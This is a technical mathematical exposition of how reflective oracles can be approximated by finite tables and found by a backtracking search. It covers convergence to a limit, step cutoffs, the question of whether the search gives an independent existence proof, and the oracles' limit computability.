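A machine that stops in one of these ways outputs nothing. With k = 3 and an entry of 1/2, a call returns 1 or 0 with probability 3/8 each, and stops the machine with probability 1/4. With k = 10 and the same entry, a call stops the machine with probability about 0.002.

Let P_k(1) and P_k(0) be the probabilities that a machine M outputs 1 and 0 under these rules, and let P(1) and P(0) be the same probabilities when M runs with a complete oracle O. If every entry is within 2^−k of O's answer probability, then P_k(1) ≤ P(1) and P_k(0) ≤ P(0). A call is then no more likely than O to return either answer, so every sequence of answers is at most as likely as it is with O, and the other two rules can only remove outputs.

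### Which tables pass

A table is *k-partially reflective* if it satisfies two conditions for each of its k queries (M, p):

- if P_k(1) > p, the entry is 1;
- if P_k(0) > 1 − p, the entry is 0.

These conditions loosen those for a reflective oracle by replacing the true probabilities with underestimates. A program can check them in finite time. It runs each machine in the table for k steps on every combination of coin flips and oracle answers, then separately adds up the probabilities of the runs that output 1 and those that output 0. All of these numbers are rational, so the program can compare them with p exactly.

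The liar machine L outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer to (L, 1/2). When k is large enough for the table to include this query and for L to finish within k steps, an entry of v makes L output 1 with probability 1 − v − 2^−k and 0 with probability v − 2^−k. If v were below 1/2 − 2^−k, the first probability would be greater than 1/2, so v would have to be 1. If v were above 1/2 + 2^−k, the second would be greater than 1/2, so v would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictions, and since entries are multiples of 2^−k, v must be 1/2 − 2^−k, 1/2 or 1/2 + 2^−k.

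| k | Permitted entries for the liar machine |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3/8, 1/2, 5/8 |
| 6 | 31/64, 1/2, 33/64 |
| 10 | 511/1024, 1/2, 513/1024 |

The first row is only illustrative because a real liar machine needs more than three steps to write out its own code. As k grows, the permitted entries approach 1/2, the only answer probability a reflective oracle can have here.

The chance of stopping also makes rounding harmless. The machine that calls the oracle twice about itself, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1, needs the oracle to answer 1 with probability 1/√2, which no table can contain because table entries are rational. Without the chance of stopping, any entry would put one of the machine's output probabilities above 1/2, and every table that included the query would fail once k was large enough for the machine to finish. With the chance of stopping, the entry 724/1024 passes at k =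 10, because the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.4976 and 0 with probability 0.4985, so neither condition applies.

### The search

A table for k + 1 queries *extends* a table for k queries if their common entries differ by at most 2^−(k+1). Each old entry can therefore stay the same or move by one step of the new, finer grid. The entry for the new query can be any value on that grid.

The search starts with a table for one query. At each stage it moves to the first extension it finds that passes the check. If there is none, it backtracks to the previous table and tries that table's next extension. Two tables can have an extension in common. For example, an entry of 1/4 can come from either 0 or 1/2. The 2025 paper therefore describes the search structure as a directed graph, while the 2016 paper calls it a tree. The 2025 paper also notes that the search never has to return to a table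 whose extensions it has already exhausted.

Dead ends occur because a table can pass the check before its machines have finished. Suppose L takes six steps, and the search gives the query (L, 1/2) the entry 0 at k = 2. The table passes because L outputs nothing in two steps. By k = 6 the entry can rise by at most 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 15/64, but the smallest permitted entry is then 31/64. Every extension therefore fails by k = 6, and the search has to go back and change the entry at k = 2 or earlier.

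Other dead ends appear much later. The machine R repeats the query (R, 1/2) until the answer is 0 and then outputs 1. The only consistent answer to this query is 1. Suppose the entry at k = 100 is about 0.995, and R makes one call per step. R then outputs 1 within 100 steps with probability about 0.39, so the table can pass. Later changes to this entry total less than 2^−100, too little to prevent the probability from rising above 1/2 at around k = 139, where every extension fails. With an entry of 0.9995, the failure would occur after nearly 1,400 steps.

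The search abandons a table only after exhausting all its extensions, their extensions, and so on. Each table has finitely many extensions, so the search exhausts them in finite time if every chain from that table ends, and never does otherwise. Assume for now that at least one infinite chain of passing tables exists. Then the search eventually reaches a one-query table that it never abandons, then a two-query extension of that table that it never abandons, and so on. The search can change its choice at each stage only finitely many times, because each stage has finitely many tables.

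### Why the limit is reflective

Once the search has settled on a table for every k, the entries for any one query converge, because they change by at most 2^−(k+1) from stage k to stage k+1. Let O be the oracle whose answer probabilities are the limits. The total change after stage k is at most 2^−k, so the stage-k table is within 2^−k of O, and P_k(1) and P_k(0) underestimate the probabilities that M outputs 1 and 0 when run with O.

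These underestimates also never fall as k grows. At the next stage, M can run for one more step and call one more query. An entry may drop by 2^−(k+1), but the amount subtracted from it shrinks from 2^−k to 2^−(k+1), which makes up for the drop. For example, an entry of 1/2 at k = 3 returns 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. If the entry falls to 7/16 at k = 4, the probability is still 7/16 − 1/16 = 3/8.

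The 2016 paper subtracts 2^−(k+1) at stage k, half as much as the revision. With this smaller constant, the probability in the same example would fall from 7/16 to 13/32, which contradicts the paper's lemma that it can't fall. The smaller constant would also permit only the entry 1/2 for the liar machine. The 2016 proof of the lemma uses the larger constant, so the mistake was probably in the definition.

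The underestimates converge to the true probabilities. For large enough t, almost all of M's probability of outputting 1 comes from runs of at most t steps. Those runs involve finitely many queries, all of which eventually appear in the table. The table's entries for these queries converge to O's answers, and the chance of stopping at each call goes to zero, so P_k(1) converges to P(1). The same argument shows that P_k(0) converges to P(0).

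Suppose P(1) > p. Then P_k(1) > p for all sufficiently large k, so every later table that includes the query (M, p) must give it the entry 1, and the limit is 1. If P(0) > 1 − p, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0. The oracle O is therefore reflective in the looser sense, which was the goal of the proof in the 2016 paper.

### Securing a single cutoff

When a machine may never halt, the 2016 search can settle on answers under the looser conditions that no single cutoff would produce. Wyeth and colleagues wanted a step reflective oracle, so they added two requirements to the check. For each machine, the entries must not increase as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold may have an entry strictly between 0 and 1.

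An entry strictly between 0 and 1 at stage k is at least 2^−k away from both. The changes from then to any later stage total less than 2^−k, so the entry never becomes exactly 0 or 1. Each machine therefore has at most one threshold whose entry is ever strictly between 0 and 1. At all its other thresholds the entry is always 0 or always 1, because no single change is large enough to move it from one to the other. The thresholds with entry 1 lie below those with entry 0. Since every rational threshold eventually appears in the table, exactly one number q, the cutoff, separates the two groups. It lies between P(1) and 1 − P(0), because the limit also satisfies the looser conditions.

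With more than two output symbols, each symbol has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. A finite table confines each cutoff to a range, from the highest threshold with entry 1 to the lowest threshold with entry 0. The 2025 check also requires the lower ends of these ranges to add up to at most 1 and the upper ends to at least 1. Suppose a machine loops forever and the possible symbols are *a*, *b* and *c*. A table with entry 1 at threshold 0.4 for all three symbols fails because the cutoffs would add up to at least 1.2, and a table with entry 0 at threshold 0.3 for all three fails because they would add up to at most 0.9. As the table grows, the ranges shrink to single points whose sum must be exactly 1.

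### Is this an independent existence proof?

Everything so far depends on the assumption that an infinite chain of passing tables exists. Without one, the search would run out of tables and stop.

Wyeth and colleagues derive the chain from a given reflective oracle. For each k, they round its first k answer probabilities to the nearest multiple of 2^−k. For the two-call machine, whose answer probability is 1/√2, the rounded values for k = 1 to 5 are 1/2, 3/4, 3/4, 11/16 and 23/32. Successive roundings differ by less than 2^−k, and both are multiples of 2^−(k+1), so they differ by at most 2^−(k+1), as the definition of an extension requires. Each rounded table also passes the check. If P_k(1) > p, then P(1) > p too, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 1, which rounding leaves unchanged.

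The 2025 argument takes its reflective oracle from the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem, so it isn't an independent existence proof. The 2016 paper's lemma about the infinite chain also starts from a reflective oracle, whose existence it takes from the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues. The paper nevertheless says that it gives "a constructive proof for the existence of reflective oracles", unlike the 2015 proof, which it calls non-constructive. In both papers the search is an explicit procedure, but the guarantee that it never runs out of tables is not constructive.

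A weaker guarantee can replace this one. The search never stops if there is a chain of k passing tables for every k, since it then reaches every depth. Proving that such chains exist requires only Nash's theorem. For each k, we alter the machines in the first k queries so that they output 0 if they are still running after k steps or if they call a later query. We also redirect every call about an original machine to its altered version. The queries about the altered machines form a finite, closed and bounded set, so the game described earlier gives exact answers for them. Rounding the first answer to a multiple of 1/2, the first two to multiples of 1/4, and so on up to all k answers gives a chain of k tables. These tables pass for the same reason as before, because a shorter run with a rougher table still underestimates how often the altered machine outputs 1. It also underestimates how often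 the altered machine outputs 0, since the alteration only adds zeros.

With this change, the search proves that reflective oracles exist, and it needs neither the infinite-dimensional theorem nor the axiom of choice. It still needs a fixed-point theorem, because the proof of Nash's theorem uses one.

Proving that reflective oracles exist would be hard without using fixed points at all, because their existence implies Brouwer's theorem, as SamEisenstat (2017) shows in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*. In one dimension, given a continuous map h from the interval [0, 1] to itself, a machine can use the oracle to estimate the probability x that it outputs 1, then output 1 with probability h(x). Then x = h(x), so x is a fixed point. For example, a machine can use the oracle to draw two samples of its own output, then output 0 if both are 1 and output 1 otherwise.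 This gives x = 1 − x², so x ≈ 0.618.

For maps that no program can compute, SamEisenstat stores the map in an ordinary oracle and constructs a reflective oracle for machines that can also consult the ordinary one. SamEisenstat calls this derivation of Brouwer's theorem circular, because the known proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. But the derivation implies that any existence proof that avoided fixed-point theorems and still worked when machines had an extra oracle would give a new proof of Brouwer's theorem.

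### Limit computability

The search shows that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce rational approximations that converge to each of its answer probabilities. As Kusum notes, the definition doesn't require a computable rate of convergence. The program has a current estimate whenever it is stopped, but no general method can tell whether the search will later abandon the table that the estimate came from. A program that could bound the error would make the oracle computable, which the diagonal argument rules out. Any limit-computable function is computable with a halting oracle, so if a machine could decide halting by calling this reflective oracle, it could also calculate the oracle's answers, and the same diagonal argument would apply. Unlike the 2014 version, then, a reflective oracle can't always serve as a halting oracle. The reflective oracle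 built earlier from truth-tellers does decide halting, so it isn't limit computable.

According to a comment on the forum post *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for machines that can consult them is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. This is a stronger property than limit computability, because every low oracle is limit computable but some limit-computable oracles, such as the halting oracle, are not low. The post concerns oracles that guess the output of an ordinary program, and may guess anything if the program never halts. It proves that no machine can decide halting with every such oracle. The commenter points out that this follows from the low basis theorem, which says that any infinite binary tree that a program can generate has a low infinite path.
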